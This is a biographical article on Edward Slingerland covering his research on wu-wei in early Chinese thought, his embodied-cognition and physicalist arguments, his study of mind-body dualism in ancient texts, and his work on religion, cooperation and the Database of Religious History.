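# Edward Slingerland: scholar of early Chinese thought, cognitive scientist of religion and commentator on AI

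## Education, academic posts and the study of effortless action

Edward Slingerland (born 1968) is a scholar of early Chinese thought at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver who brings cognitive science and evolutionary theory into philosophy and the study of religion. In a short 2015 essay, Slingerland argued that AI systems are tools without goals of their own, and that fears of an AI takeover rest on a false analogy with humans. Slingerland specializes in Confucius and came to the question of AI through a puzzle about metaphor in ancient Chinese texts, which led first to the sciences of the mind and then to evolutionary psychology.

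According to his Edge biography, Slingerland earned a BA in Chinese at Stanford in 1991, an MA in classical Chinese at Berkeley in 1994 and a doctorate in religious studies at Stanford in 1998. His dissertation was supervised by Philip J. Ivanhoe, who later sharply criticized its main idea. Slingerland taught for a year at the University of Colorado, Boulder, and then for six years at the University of Southern California, in religion and East Asian languages. In 2005 he moved to UBC to take up a Canada Research Chair in Chinese Thought and Embodied Cognition, which he held until 2015. (Embodied cognition is the view that having a body and using it shapes how people think.) He moved from Asian studies to the philosophy department in 2021. Since the 2025–26 academic year he has worked half-time at UBC and spent January to June as a visiting professor of religion at Dartmouth College, according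 to *About Edward Slingerland* on his website.

### Wu-wei as a shared ideal

Most of the texts that Slingerland studies date from the Warring States period (5th to 3rd centuries BCE), when rival Chinese states were conquering one another and philosophers travelled from court to court offering advice. The Confucians among them believed in lifelong training in ritual, music and the classics. The *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi*, which later readers grouped together as Daoist, argue that such training mostly produces hypocrites. *Effortless Action* (Slingerland 2000), an article that shares its main title with his later book, argues that wu-wei, literally "not doing", was the central ideal of both camps, although it is usually considered a Daoist idea.

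On this reading, wu-wei describes a person's state of mind, whatever they are doing. Someone in wu-wei acts from inclination, without long deliberation or inner struggle, and the action still fits the situation. Slingerland distinguishes this from reflex and habit because the person concentrates hard, adapts as circumstances change and may even pause to weigh options, all with the same ease. The best-known example is Cook Ding in the *Zhuangzi*, who has cut up oxen for nineteen years without dulling his blade because he follows the animal's structure and guides the knife through its openings.

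Slingerland grants that wu-wei, or effortless action, feels much like flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in a task, as when athletes are "in the zone". But he calls wu-wei a religious ideal because the Chinese thinkers tied it to a picture of the universe. They believed that a person in wu-wei was in harmony with the Way (*dao*), the right order of things, and so acquired *de*, a charismatic power that makes other people trust and follow its owner. Wu-wei was also skill at being human, so it covered a whole life, unlike skill at the piano, which an atrocious person can have.

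Earlier scholars had mostly studied wu-wei as a method of government, in which the ruler sits still and the state runs itself. The sinologist Roger Ames had written a careful book on that subject. Slingerland thought the personal ideal was more basic and the political use derived from it.

### Metaphor as evidence

An obvious weakness in the claim of a shared ideal was that the term wu-wei is rare or absent in some of the texts. It never occurs in the *Mencius*, a major Confucian text, and occurs only once in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, in a passage that may be a late addition. The oldest part of the *Zhuangzi* uses it only three times. Slingerland conceded this in 2000 and replied that people can have a concept without a fixed word for it. That is true, but it gives readers no way to tell whether a story that lacks the word is about wu-wei.

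In the Edge talk *The Paradox of Wu-Wei*, Slingerland (2014) admitted that his dissertation had no better method than to set the stories side by side and hope the likeness was plain. Oxford University Press had already accepted it for publication when a graduate student at Colorado gave him *Philosophy in the Flesh*, by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. He held back the manuscript and rewrote all of it.

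Lakoff and Johnson supplied the theory of conceptual metaphor, which holds that people use a concrete, often bodily, domain to think about an abstract one. In *Conceptions of the Self in the Zhuangzi*, a 2004 article, Slingerland explains the theory with their example of life as a journey. In daily life, getting what one wants often means going somewhere, such as to the water cooler for a drink, so people come to associate achieving a purpose with reaching a place. They build this association into a larger scheme in which the person is a traveller, goals are destinations and a life plan is an itinerary. People then use the scheme to reason. Someone who feels "sidetracked" concludes that pressing on will make matters worse and that they should go back to where they took the wrong turn. Speakers can also extend the scheme in new ways, as Slingerland does with an invented country song about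 lacking a boarding pass for the airplane of life. Lakoff and Johnson take this to mean that the metaphor is part of how people think, and that particular phrases only express it.

This approach appeals to scholars of ancient texts because human bodies have changed little in 2,400 years. Modern readers know how it feels to drift with a current or strain against a load, and can use that knowledge as what Slingerland calls a "decoder key" to a distant culture. He found that the stories he had thought of as wu-wei stories shared a set of perhaps fifteen metaphors. Some are about following or going along with something, others about ease, and others about forgetting oneself. *Effortless Action* (Slingerland, 2003) treats wu-wei as the most general member of this set and gives each major text a chapter named after its leading image.

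In the *Analects*, effortless action is being at ease in virtue. Confucius glides through court ceremony as though on wings, his robes never out of place. In the *Laozi*, things happen "so-of-itself" once people stop interfering, and the follower of the Way does less every day until nothing remains to do. The chapter on the *Zhuangzi* is titled "The tenuous self", after a disciple who learns to "fast" the mind until he can no longer find the self he started with and a deeper spirit acts in its place. Mencius, the 4th-century BCE Confucian, writes of sprouts of virtue that grow, while Xunzi, a later Confucian who thought human nature bad, writes of warped wood that a craftsman must steam and straighten. Both describe the perfected person as a dancer, but they disagree about how a person reaches that state. For Mencius, the joy of virtue sets the feet tapping before anyone notices, whereas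 Xunzi's dancer moves perfectly because years of drill have removed the awkwardness.

### Trying not to try

These thinkers all want people to be in wu-wei and believe that they are not there yet. People therefore have to try to reach a state of not trying, and the trying seems bound to keep them from reaching it. Slingerland calls this the paradox of wu-wei, and argues that much early Chinese theorising about human nature, education and government consists of attempts to deal with it.

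In *Analects* 2.4, Confucius sums up his own life. He set his heart on learning at fifteen, and at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds of propriety. Right conduct had become effortless, but only after fifty-five years of work, which raises the question of what the work did. If he had no love of virtue at fifteen, it is hard to see how practising the rites would give him any. Drill can make a pianist out of a bored child, because an audience judges only the performance. But generosity depends on motive, so a person who gives to the poor for the tax relief is not generous, however often they give. Training of this kind could just as well produce what Confucius called the "thief of virtue", a village worthy who does everything correctly and means none of it. If Confucius already loved virtue at fifteen, then training did not supply what mattered most.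 Slingerland points out that Confucius himself sometimes remarked that ritual is of use only to people with the right native substance.

Mencius takes the opposite approach. Everyone, he thought, is born with the beginnings of virtue, which need tending as a farmer tends a crop. Mindscape's *Edward Slingerland on Confucianism, Daoism, and Wu Wei*, a 2021 podcast interview, includes Mencius's story of an impatient farmer from the state of Song who pulled on his sprouts to help them grow and killed them. The moral is to try, but not too hard. This is sensible advice but awkward to follow, because constantly checking whether you are trying too hard is itself a way of trying too hard. Mencius also has to explain why so few people are good if everyone is born with the beginnings of virtue.

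Slingerland sorts the early answers into two kinds. The internalist view, found in Mencius, the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi*, is that the resources for wu-wei are already inside us and need only room to develop. The externalist view, found in Xunzi and most likely Confucius, is that we lack them and must acquire them from tradition through long training. In the 2000 article he writes that each answer "merely chooses a horn of the dilemma upon which to impale itself". Internalists cannot explain why we are not already good, so they let some discipline back in. Mencius, for example, treats the rites and the classics as indispensable in passages that could almost be Xunzi's. Externalists cannot explain what would motivate a beginner who has no feeling for virtue, or how the first sages, who were human too, invented morality. Xunzi eventually grants people an inborn distaste for disorder, which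 is an internalist idea.

The dispute continued after all of these thinkers had died. Chan (Zen) Buddhists argued over whether enlightenment comes suddenly or by degrees. The "sudden" party won and declared that everyone has a pure Buddha-nature from the start, but its heirs then split over much the same question. The neo-Confucians, who revived Confucian thought centuries later, split over it too. Slingerland also found the tension in bamboo manuscripts from a tomb at Guodian, which was sealed around 300 BCE and opened in the 1990s, so no later editor had altered them. *The Problem of Moral Spontaneity in the Guodian Corpus* (Slingerland, 2008) argues that these manuscripts treat family feeling as natural and political ties as artificial, yet make social order depend on political ties becoming spontaneous too.

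Slingerland infers from this persistence that the paradox is genuine and has no solution. The evidence is suggestive, but a problem that was only very hard in practice would also keep coming back. Ivanhoe published a critique in 2007 that Slingerland has described as "very scathing". *The Paradox of Wuwei* (2013), an article in *Asian Philosophy*, describes Ivanhoe as treating the supposed paradox as a riddle that might have an answer. The article sides with Slingerland on the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi* but proposes ways to overcome or at least soften the difficulty.

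The philosopher David Wong argued that the images of craft and growth fit together, since a good carver works with the grain of the wood. In *Crafting Bowls, Cultivating Sprouts*, Slingerland (2015) replied that the ancient authors used the two images against each other. When an opponent compared moral training to making cups and bowls from a willow, Mencius objected that carving mutilates the tree. The images also went with different advice about tradition. Confucius rebuked a disciple who wanted to drop a sheep sacrifice that had lost its meaning (*Analects* 3.17), whereas Mencius told a student troubled by a passage in the *Book of History* that one cannot believe everything in the classics. Slingerland did agree that any workable modern account must borrow from both sides, which concedes a good deal to Wong on ethics and leaves their disagreement mainly about history.

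### The *Analects* translation and the case against a single ideal

Slingerland's English translation of the *Analects* also appeared in 2003, with selections from traditional Chinese commentaries, and a shorter edition, *The Essential Analects*, followed in 2006. The commentaries help because the book consists of sayings and brief scenes, many of which are obscure in a bare translation. Confucius wrote none of it himself; his followers handed it down. Slingerland told Mindscape that roughly the first half is probably early and records the teachings fairly well. The Edge biography describes the translation as the new standard in English, though author biographies tend to be favorable. The translation also reflects Slingerland's own thesis by presenting wu-wei as a central theme of the *Analects*.

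*Effortless Action* won the American Academy of Religion's award for the best first book in the history of religions. Specialists were more divided, and the most searching objection came from Chris Fraser, a scholar of early Chinese philosophy. *Wuwei (無為)*, a discussion on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way in which Fraser took part, quotes Fraser's review at length. Fraser thought specialists would benefit from the book's readings of individual texts but called its overarching theses "fundamentally misconceived".

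Fraser objected that the term *wu-wei* plays almost no role in Confucian texts. He also argued that *wei* means to do or to act, probably with some motive of one's own, and has nothing particular to do with exertion. *Wu-wei* would then mean not acting from one's own desires, plans or education. Catching a ball by reflex would qualify, and so would doing nothing at all. Fraser added that, as far as he could recall, none of the stories about skill in the *Zhuangzi*, including Cook Ding's, mentions *wu-wei*, and that in the *Laozi* the term is chiefly a political recommendation.

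Slingerland answers Fraser's first point by distinguishing words from concepts. The 2004 article on the *Zhuangzi* describes the habit of inferring a missing idea from a missing word as "a kind of word fetishism". This is fair, but it does not address Fraser's second point, that the texts which do use the word may use it for something other than effortlessness. The metaphor evidence does not settle the matter either. Slingerland says he had picked out the wu-wei stories before he noticed which metaphors they shared. And if images of ease and following come from the body all humans share, finding them in both Confucian and Daoist writing is weak evidence for one specifically Chinese ideal. Fraser remarked that Xunzi stresses effortlessness at the highest levels of ethical cultivation, which supports half of Slingerland's case. A reader can accept that the Confucians prized effortless virtue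 and still doubt that the Daoists meant this by wu-wei. Some version of the paradox also survives on Fraser's reading, since a person who sets out to stop acting on intentions has formed an intention to do so.

Rina Marie Camus later objected that the search for universal patterns flattened the differences between traditions. In *Metaphor, Blending, and Cultural Variation*, Slingerland (2017) answered that his early work had stressed what humans share because so many colleagues then believed that culture and language shape everything. He added that even the 2003 book had allowed for metaphors peculiar to one culture, such as those drawn from Chinese methods of managing water. By 2005, he wrote, he had largely moved on to a theory of conceptual blending, in which people combine several source images into a new idea that no single bodily experience supplies. He had set this theory out at length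 in *What Science Offers the Humanities* (2008), which he complained his colleagues in Chinese studies had hardly read.

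## Joining cognitive science to the humanities

In his wu-wei studies, Slingerland had assumed that similarities between human bodies help a modern reader understand the *Zhuangzi*. *What Science Offers the Humanities* (2008) makes the much broader claim that scholars of any culture should let discoveries about the human mind limit the theories they propose. Slingerland compares this to molecular biology, where a hypothesis that violates well-established chemistry is either wrong or a reason to revise the chemistry. He adapted part of the book for the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* as *Who's Afraid of Reductionism?* (2008), which drew a hostile response in the same issue.

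### Between objectivism and "history all the way down"

*What Science Offers the Humanities* rejects two accounts of knowledge. Slingerland calls the older one objectivism, the view that the mind represents a world outside it and disembodied reason checks whether the representations match that world. In his chapter on objectivism, he writes that it remains strong mainly in philosophy departments, but also survives in history and classics and as the default view of humanists with little interest in theory.

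The other account is strong social constructivism, the postmodern view that people have access only to representations made by their culture or language. Slingerland's example is Russell McCutcheon, a scholar of religion who wrote that everyone in the field agrees it is "history ... all the way down". Slingerland was puzzled that scholars who profess this still demand accurate quotation, coherent argument and material evidence. Those standards make little sense if no account is closer to the truth than any other.

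Slingerland traces both objectivism and constructivism to mind-body dualism, the belief that mind and body are different kinds of thing. Objectivists picture a detached mind observing the world, and constructivists keep the detached mind but give up the claim that it can know the world. Slingerland starts instead from a mind that is part of a body and already interacts with the things around it. He promises a stable stock of knowledge that people with similar bodies and senses can check together, but not eternal truths.

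He illustrates this with a spoof by Marty Smith, "The Jean-Paul Sartre Cookbook", in which Sartre makes an omelette out of a cigarette, some coffee and four tiny stones and feeds it to the writer André Malraux, who throws up. Slingerland admits that the joke is unfair, since existentialists and postmodernists accept that people have similar stomachs and deny only that they share anything at the level of meaning. He answers that a liking for sugar is not different in kind from a preference for light over darkness or truth over falsity. Albert Camus said he rejected every scale of values, yet his hero, who faces a meaningless world with open eyes, moves readers because they already think it better to be awake than asleep and brave than cowardly. Camus was original in redirecting those reactions, so that courage now meant giving up the old certainties instead of defending them.

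A preference for truth is a long step from a taste for sugar. Even if people everywhere prefer truth to falsity, much still depends on culture, such as what counts as true and when a comforting lie is kinder. Slingerland allows for some of this, since he says only that bodies constrain what cultures can invent. Readers also disagreed about whether anyone actually held the views he was attacking. DeConick (2011), in *Mellon Seminar Reflection 13*, recognised the same problems with postmodern theory and could not imagine a more courageous book. But Science on Religion's *Review of recent religion-and-science articles* (2008) suggested that his target might be "an outdated straw man".

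### Physicalism with several levels

Many humanists would agree that minds are embodied until they saw what Slingerland thinks follows. If the mind is the working brain and body, then thoughts are physical states, each causing the next, and no separate self directs them. This is physicalism, the view that minds are wholly physical. The chapter on reductionism in *What Science Offers the Humanities* leads up to it with a list of claims. One is that evolution produced the senses, which few readers would dispute. The next is that it produced the mind as a whole, including differences between people in intelligence and empathy. The last is that human beings differ from robots only in complexity and are "causally determined, purely physical systems".

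Critics usually call such a view reductionist. Slingerland replies that every worthwhile explanation is reductive, because it traces something to more basic causes or principles. A scholar who interprets a Hindu myth psychoanalytically does this as much as any neuroscientist.

He tests the point on an example that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz used to defend the independence of the humanities. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys, one whose eyelid twitches and one who winks conspiratorially, and held that no photograph could capture the difference. Geertz concluded that students of culture need "thick description", an account of what the movement means. In his later chapter *Mind-Body Dualism and the Two Cultures*, Slingerland says most humanists have this contrast in mind when they separate their work from science. But he points out that twitches and winks use different nerves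 and muscles, so a camera can record the difference, and people spot it at once. Damage to particular parts of the brain can disable particular steps in this ability, which suggests that scientists can study how it works.

Slingerland grants that "Why is this person winking at me?" is a question for novelists, historians and anthropologists. This is a large concession, since Geertz was interested in the larger story, but it is consistent with Slingerland's physicalism, which allows several levels of explanation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam supplied the standard illustration. A square peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across, because the peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches. Tracking the peg's molecules would add nothing useful to this explanation, even though the peg is made only of molecules. Explaining behavior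 by wants and beliefs is similar. To predict that someone will duck when you throw a brick at them, you assume that they see it and would rather not be hit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and it is much faster than tracing the light into the eye and the signals along the nerves.

Slingerland calls his position weak emergence. On this view, new patterns appear at higher levels and we need new concepts to describe them, but no new kind of stuff appears. Defenders of strong emergence think consciousness is something more than such a pattern. Thomas Nagel argued that we could not learn what it is like to be a bat from any number of facts about bats. John Searle argued that no outside description captures the intentionality of thought, which is the fact that thoughts are about something.

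Slingerland dismisses the appeal to inner experience as an article of faith. He answers the broader doubt that mere matter could think by pointing to artificial intelligence. Following Dennett, he wrote that machines had beaten chess grandmasters and passed the Turing test by holding a free-form conversation, so plain mechanisms could do what people had thought only minds could do. The claim about the Turing test was overstated in 2008, though it no longer is. The larger problem is that a chess program shows what a system can do but doesn't answer Nagel's question of what, if anything, it is like to be that system. Slingerland does not claim to have proved physicalism, however. He says that if enough replicable evidence for a non-physical, thinking substance turned up, it would be unscientific not to be a dualist.

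### Robots that cannot believe it

Dennett expects people to get used to physicalism, as they got used to the idea that the earth goes around the sun. Slingerland disagrees. Accepting the new astronomy meant overruling the senses, but it did not contradict any inborn theory of the solar system. People do seem to be built to develop a theory of mind, the tendency to explain behaviour by invisible wants, beliefs and choices. They apply it to one another, to dots moving on a screen and to computers that seem to erase their files on purpose. Physicalism directly contradicts this tendency, which explains the heading "We Are Robots Designed Not to Believe that We Are Robots" in the 2008 article.

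The "designer" here is natural selection. Parents may love their children because genes for such love spread, but this works only if the parents sincerely feel it. Knowing the explanation does not make the love less real to them.

One objection is that Slingerland evidently does believe that he is a robot. He answers that people also tend to look for the causes beneath appearances, and to prefer them once found. Viewers of *The Matrix*, for example, despise the man who betrays his friends for a life of luxury in a simulation, even though he will not remember that it is simulated and his steak will taste as good as a real one. So people end up holding both views and using each where it works. They rely on physicalism when they treat mental illness with drugs, and on talk of persons and choices in most of daily life. Slingerland calls this "walking the two paths", a phrase from the *Zhuangzi*,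 where the sage sees from Heaven's point of view that human distinctions are contingent but still lives by them.

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people cannot make sense of their own conduct without values such as freedom and dignity, so these values are as real for them as anything in physics. For this reason, Taylor rejected a purely scientific account of human life. Slingerland treats people's need for these values as a fact about human psychology, which a scientific account can explain. Edge lists Taylor and Dennett among those who praised the 2008 book, although Slingerland argues with both.

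How firmly people are stuck with their theory of mind is less clear than Slingerland suggests. Experiments in which people see purpose in moving shapes show that the tendency is strong, but not that it is impossible to outgrow. He also points to psychopaths, who can think of other people as mechanisms, and to severely depressed people, who find the world mechanical and meaningless and can barely act. These cases suggest that losing the tendency does harm, though both conditions involve many other problems.

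Francisca Cho and Richard Squier, who also had a sceptical article in the same issue, answered Slingerland in *Reductionism* (2008), subtitled "be afraid, be very afraid". According to Science on Religion, most of their response argued that reductive theories of human nature do real moral damage. The reviewer found their cases conjectural, and added that evolutionary theory would also fare badly if people judged theories by prevailing standards of decency. Slingerland replied in the two-page *Reply to Cho and Squier* (2008), and their *Reply to Slingerland* (2008) responded to his criticism of their own article. His original article had already addressed the moral charge by arguing that the inborn tendencies that make physicalism so hard to believe also protect people from nihilism and despair. This prediction is testable, but the article includes no study of people who have come to accept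 physicalism.

The reviewer's own objections are harder to answer. Slingerland offers readers a choice between robots and magic, and writes as though evolutionary psychology were the whole of cognitive science. He also repeats Nietzsche's joke about Kant, who explained that a certain kind of judgment is possible "by virtue of a faculty", to show that "learning" is just as empty an explanation of human behaviour. But until someone shows how the brain carries them out, the same joke applies to the mental "mechanisms" of evolutionary psychologists, including the theory-of-mind module on which Slingerland's claim about robots depends. The behaviour attributed to that module is well documented, whether or not a dedicated module produces it.

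### Data from dead minds

The 2008 book mostly urges humanists to learn from scientists, but Slingerland also wanted scientists to take culture seriously. In *Good and Bad Reductionism: Acknowledging the Power of Culture* (2008), he supported the call to connect the sciences and the humanities but warned that some kinds of reduction are better than others. Slingerland and Mark Collard then edited the collection *Creating Consilience* (2012), whose title uses the biologist E. O. Wilson's word for uniting the two. *Consilience in the Cognitive Scientific Study of Religion* (2014) cites that volume in calling the relationship a "two-way street", in which humanists can offer scientists "data from dead minds". Psychologists can test only living people, so a claim about all humans also needs evidence from the texts and objects that earlier people left behind.

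Slingerland's claim that theory of mind makes everyone a dualist by instinct implies that the early Chinese were dualists too, but many sinologists said that they were not. One word, *xin*, means both the heart and the seat of thought, which gives the sinologists some support. Bryan Van Norden, a specialist in Chinese philosophy, told Language Log that early philosophers used the word in a way that crosses the modern Western division between emotion and cognition. Roger Ames went further in *"Bodyheartminding" (Xin 心)* (2015), translating *xin* as "bodyheartminding" and using Confucian vocabulary to think through William James's and John Dewey's attempts to escape dualism.

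In *Mind and Body in Early China* (Oxford University Press, December 2018, often dated 2019), Slingerland attacks what he calls strong holism, the claim that the early Chinese saw no qualitative difference between mind and body. According to Hilary A. Smith's 2021 review, he regards this claim as a new form of Orientalism. Nineteenth-century writers said that the Chinese were incapable of scientific thought. Their successors praise the Chinese for a wholeness that the West has lost, and Slingerland thinks this praise is just as misleading.

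Slingerland himself argues that the early Chinese were "weak" dualists. They thought of mind and body as different in quality and sometimes at odds, but accepted that each affects the other. They had nothing like Descartes's doctrine of a mental substance exempt from physical law. Mencius, for instance, said that the *xin* gives orders and the other parts of the body follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy* discusses another of Slingerland's examples, a story in the *Zhuangzi*. In it, piglets nursing at their dead mother suddenly run away, because they had loved whatever moved her body rather than the body itself.

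### Counting the heart

Slingerland acknowledges that his readings are controversial, and scholars can usually find a passage to suit their case. He therefore wanted a method that did not depend on his choice of examples. On his website, in *Journal Articles*, he explains that a grant from an Oxford research centre allowed him to develop one, in which researchers sample passages from a large body of texts and coders classify them independently. Slingerland and Chudek (2011), in *The Prevalence of Mind–Body Dualism in Early China*, applied it to *xin* in texts from before 221 BCE, the year the state of Qin unified China. They found that *xin* was the only organ that writers regularly contrasted with the physical body. During the Warring States period, writers also linked it less with emotion and more with higher thought. Slingerland and Chudek connect this change with a rapid spread of literacy,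 which on their account moved the word's meaning closer to a mind–body distinction that people everywhere find natural.

Klein and Klein (2012), in "Did the Chinese Have a Change of Heart?", objected that differences of genre largely explain the change over time. If the older texts were mostly poems, say, and the later ones mostly arguments, *xin* would seem to move from feeling to thought even if its meaning stayed the same. They also called the dating of the texts extremely controversial, and thought Slingerland and Chudek's method for having coders measure weak dualism was potentially misleading. Slingerland and Chudek replied in the same issue with "The Challenges of Qualitatively Coding Ancient Texts".

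The objections about genre and dating mainly weaken the claim of a change over time. They do less to weaken the finding that writers set *xin* apart from the body, which matters more for the claim that dualism is universal. The measurement objection is the serious one for that finding, because a writer can contrast the heart with the limbs without thinking they are different kinds of thing.

In *The Distant Reading of Religious Texts* (2017), Slingerland, Logan and colleagues did the counting by computer, using a corpus from the Chinese Text Project, an online library. HECC, a UBC research centre that Slingerland co-founded, has posted the appendices, which include control pairs of words and a follow-up study on the functions of different organs.

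One of the techniques measures how often two words appear near each other. A mutual information score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the actual number of times they do so and the number expected by chance. If *xin* and a word for the body would appear near each other 10 times by chance but actually do so 80 times, the score is log₂ 8, or 3. Rare words can score highly after appearing together only a few times, so researchers often add a T-score, which also accounts for the amount of evidence. In this example, the T-score is (80 − 10)/√80, or about 7.8. Cluster analysis arranges words in a tree according to how similarly they are used, and topic modelling finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts.

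Slingerland concludes that the digital evidence, together with what scientists know about human cognition, makes strong holism untenable. Automation removes the worry that human coders see what they expect to see. But "heart" and "body" will also appear together often if writers regard them as two aspects of one thing, so someone still has to read the passages to tell whether a high co-occurrence score reflects dualism or holism.

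In the book's chapter on cognitive science, Slingerland argues that people in the Warring States had "the same factory-installed cognitive equipment" as people in modern Vancouver, and that sinologists should reject readings that ignore this. Smith found the argument for human universals compelling, and agreed that some translations, including "bodyheartminding", make the Chinese needlessly exotic. However, a scholar who interprets a text by assuming that dualism is universal cannot then count that text as independent evidence for the assumption.

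Other reviewers disagreed about the book. Jason Morgan, reviewing *Mind and Body in Early China* for the Kirk Center, thought its digital evidence devastating for holism. A reviewer quoted on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, who credited Slingerland's 2008 book with shaping his philosophy, complained that Slingerland hastily blames particular people for large failings of the field and apologises when challenged. If few sinologists hold the strong form of holism that Slingerland attacks, refuting it changes less than he suggests.

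### Literature and moral perception

Dartmouth's *Edward Slingerland* lists his latest book as *Learning to See: Literature and the Cultivation of Moral Perception*, which connects early Confucian virtue ethics with literature and the science of perception. Moral perception is the ability to notice what matters in a situation, such as a guest's embarrassment, before any reasoning begins. As the subtitle indicates, people can cultivate it, partly through literature. The Confucians' lifelong study of the classics is an obvious precedent. Slingerland had already written on related topics in a 2010 chapter on cognitive science, virtue ethics and effortless attention in early Chinese thought.

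## Religion, cooperation and two popular books

Until about 12,000 years ago, most people lived in small groups where they knew nearly everyone, but most now live among strangers and rely on them daily. Evolutionary theory explains cooperation in small groups fairly well, since people help relatives who share their genes and acquaintances who can return a favour. Both motives weaken as a group grows, because the average member is less closely related to the others, reputations are harder to track, and a cheat can move on to someone who has never heard of him. Slingerland addresses how people came to cooperate in large groups despite these problems in his research on religion, his later account of why people trust someone in wu-wei, and his book about drinking.

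### Watchful gods and costly rituals

Slingerland developed the religious part of the answer with Ara Norenzayan, a psychologist at UBC, Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, and others. They argue that theory of mind makes it easy to imagine minds without bodies, so belief in spirits needs no special explanation. But the spirits of small societies mostly take little interest in how people treat one another. An ethnographer in the Kalahari reported in 1962 that people there avenged wrongs themselves and did not think the god Gao!na cared about such wrongs.

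Some groups came to believe in gods who saw everything and punished theft or cheating. People behave better when they feel watched, so these groups could keep order with less effort, even among strangers. The review article *Religion and Morality* uses the phrase "eye in the sky" for this idea. According to the hypothesis, such groups then won more wars, attracted more migrants and had more children, and their neighbours copied them. Norenzayan, Henrich and Slingerland call this process, which required no planning, cultural group selection, because competition between groups determines which beliefs spread.

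Shared belief helps strangers trust each other only if they can tell that it is sincere, and anyone can claim to fear a god. Fasting, celibacy and painful initiations are better evidence, because few people would put up with them for a god they did not believe in. They work as commitment signals, hard-to-fake behaviour that shows a person can be trusted. They also persuade onlookers, especially children, to take up the belief. *The Evolution of Prosocial Religions*, by Slingerland, Henrich and Norenzayan, includes such extravagant displays among five ways in which religion may have widened cooperation.

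Proponents of the hypothesis accept that markets, property rights and political institutions also helped societies to grow, and that a large society may be better at keeping belief in moralising gods alive. China matters to the argument because scholars have often described it as a great civilisation without such gods, a view Slingerland disputes. The earliest Chinese written records describe a supreme deity, the Lord on High, and by about 1000 BCE royal houses held that Heaven had given them a mandate to rule that depended on moral conduct.

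Anthropological surveys have found powerful moralising gods in fewer than 10 per cent of the smallest societies and in many of the largest. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if societies grew large first and invented such gods afterwards.

### The consortium

UBC (2012) announced a six-year study to test the idea, led by Slingerland. The study had nearly $3 million from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council and partners at 20 institutions. It became the Cultural Evolution of Religion Research Consortium and involved more than fifty researchers. Slingerland, a self-described "complete atheist" according to the *Vancouver Sun*, complained in UBC's *Digging Into Religion* (2013) that recent writers treated religion as "something dangerous or disposable".

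Part of the money paid for fieldwork. University Affairs' *Is God good* describes a researcher who planned to compare his results with those from nine other remote communities, in countries such as Tanzania and the Congo, to learn how religion affects the way people treat strangers and friends. The *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* includes 591 participants from the first round in the summer of 2013.

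Later results were mixed. *Gods are watching and so what?*, which covers 15 cultures, found no reliable link between seeing a god as moralistic and cooperating with an anonymous, distant member of the same religion. People who saw their god as punishing or as knowing a great deal did tend to cooperate more. A god's watching and punishing may therefore matter more than its interest in morality, which fits poorly with a hypothesis about moralising gods. The study had limited statistical power to test whether these beliefs work in combination.

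### The Database of Religious History

Fieldwork can show how believers behave now, but the hypothesis is about the last 12,000 years. The consortium therefore started the Database of Religious History in 2012, with Slingerland as director. He asked historians to turn what they knew into answers that a computer could compare, rather than counting words as he had in his computer studies of Chinese texts.

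*The Database of Religious History (DRH)* (Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes how scholars add entries to the database. A contributor should be at least an advanced graduate student in a relevant field. They choose a religious group, place or text, give it dates and a map, and fill in a long questionnaire. Most questions offer four answers: "Yes", "No", "Field doesn't know" and "I don't know". Answering "No" to a general question hides the more detailed questions under it. Contributors can add comments and sources, and can give different answers for elites, religious specialists and ordinary people. One of more than thirty editors must approve the entry before publication. According to UBC, some entries contain answers to more than 400 questions.

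In February 2023 the Database of Religious History had 1,000 entries and 488 expert contributors. Experts had written about three-quarters of the entries themselves, and assistants or supervised students had drafted most of the rest. In September 2025 the database added a questionnaire on individual rituals.

The project ran for its first few years on what the John Templeton Foundation calls "a skeleton budget and largely volunteer labor". The Templeton Religion Trust gave money in 2017, and the John Templeton Foundation provided $4.8 million for 2021 to 2024. In *Database of Religious History awarded largest grant for a UBC humanities research*, the UBC Faculty of Arts describes this as the university's largest grant for a single humanities project. Slingerland writes in *About* that his grants as lead investigator total over $12 million.

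When experts disagree, the database keeps their differing entries. A search for "Paul" returned five entries on the early Jesus movement, with different names, maps and dates. But experts also choose what to describe, so entries vary widely in scope. "Mediterranean Religion" covers the Roman Empire at its greatest extent and a thousand years of history, while another entry covers the Oneida Community, a small sect. Watts and colleagues objected in 2021 that such units are hard to compare. Slingerland and his co-authors replied that analysts can leave out the broad entries, but conceded that researchers must devise their own ways of sampling the rest. Coverage also grows slowly, because many humanities scholars dislike reducing their knowledge to preset answers.

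Slingerland told UBC Faculty of Arts that a clustering program, given only the questionnaire data, first divided the world's religions roughly into Asian and Mediterranean or Near Eastern ones, according to whether they taught reincarnation. *Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model* (2022) sorted combinations of 20 religious features into five clusters. Two of the clusters had neither supernatural monitoring nor supernatural punishment, features that were present in about 94 per cent of the others. This fits the idea that supernatural monitoring and punishment occur together, but it does not show whether they helped societies to grow.

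### Which came first

In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a direct test in *Nature*. They used Seshat, another historical database, which describes political units such as states and dynasties. LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* summarises the study, which covered 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. The study reported that moralising gods appeared only once societies had grown to about a million people. If that is right, such gods did not help societies reach that size, though they might have helped hold them together afterwards.

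Slingerland co-wrote a reply with fourteen others, *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021), and helped to check the historical coding. The reply pointed out that Seshat had no information about moralising gods for 490 of the 801 observations in the analysis, or 61 per cent. The 2019 paper's code treated moralising gods as absent in all 490, and the paper did not mention this.

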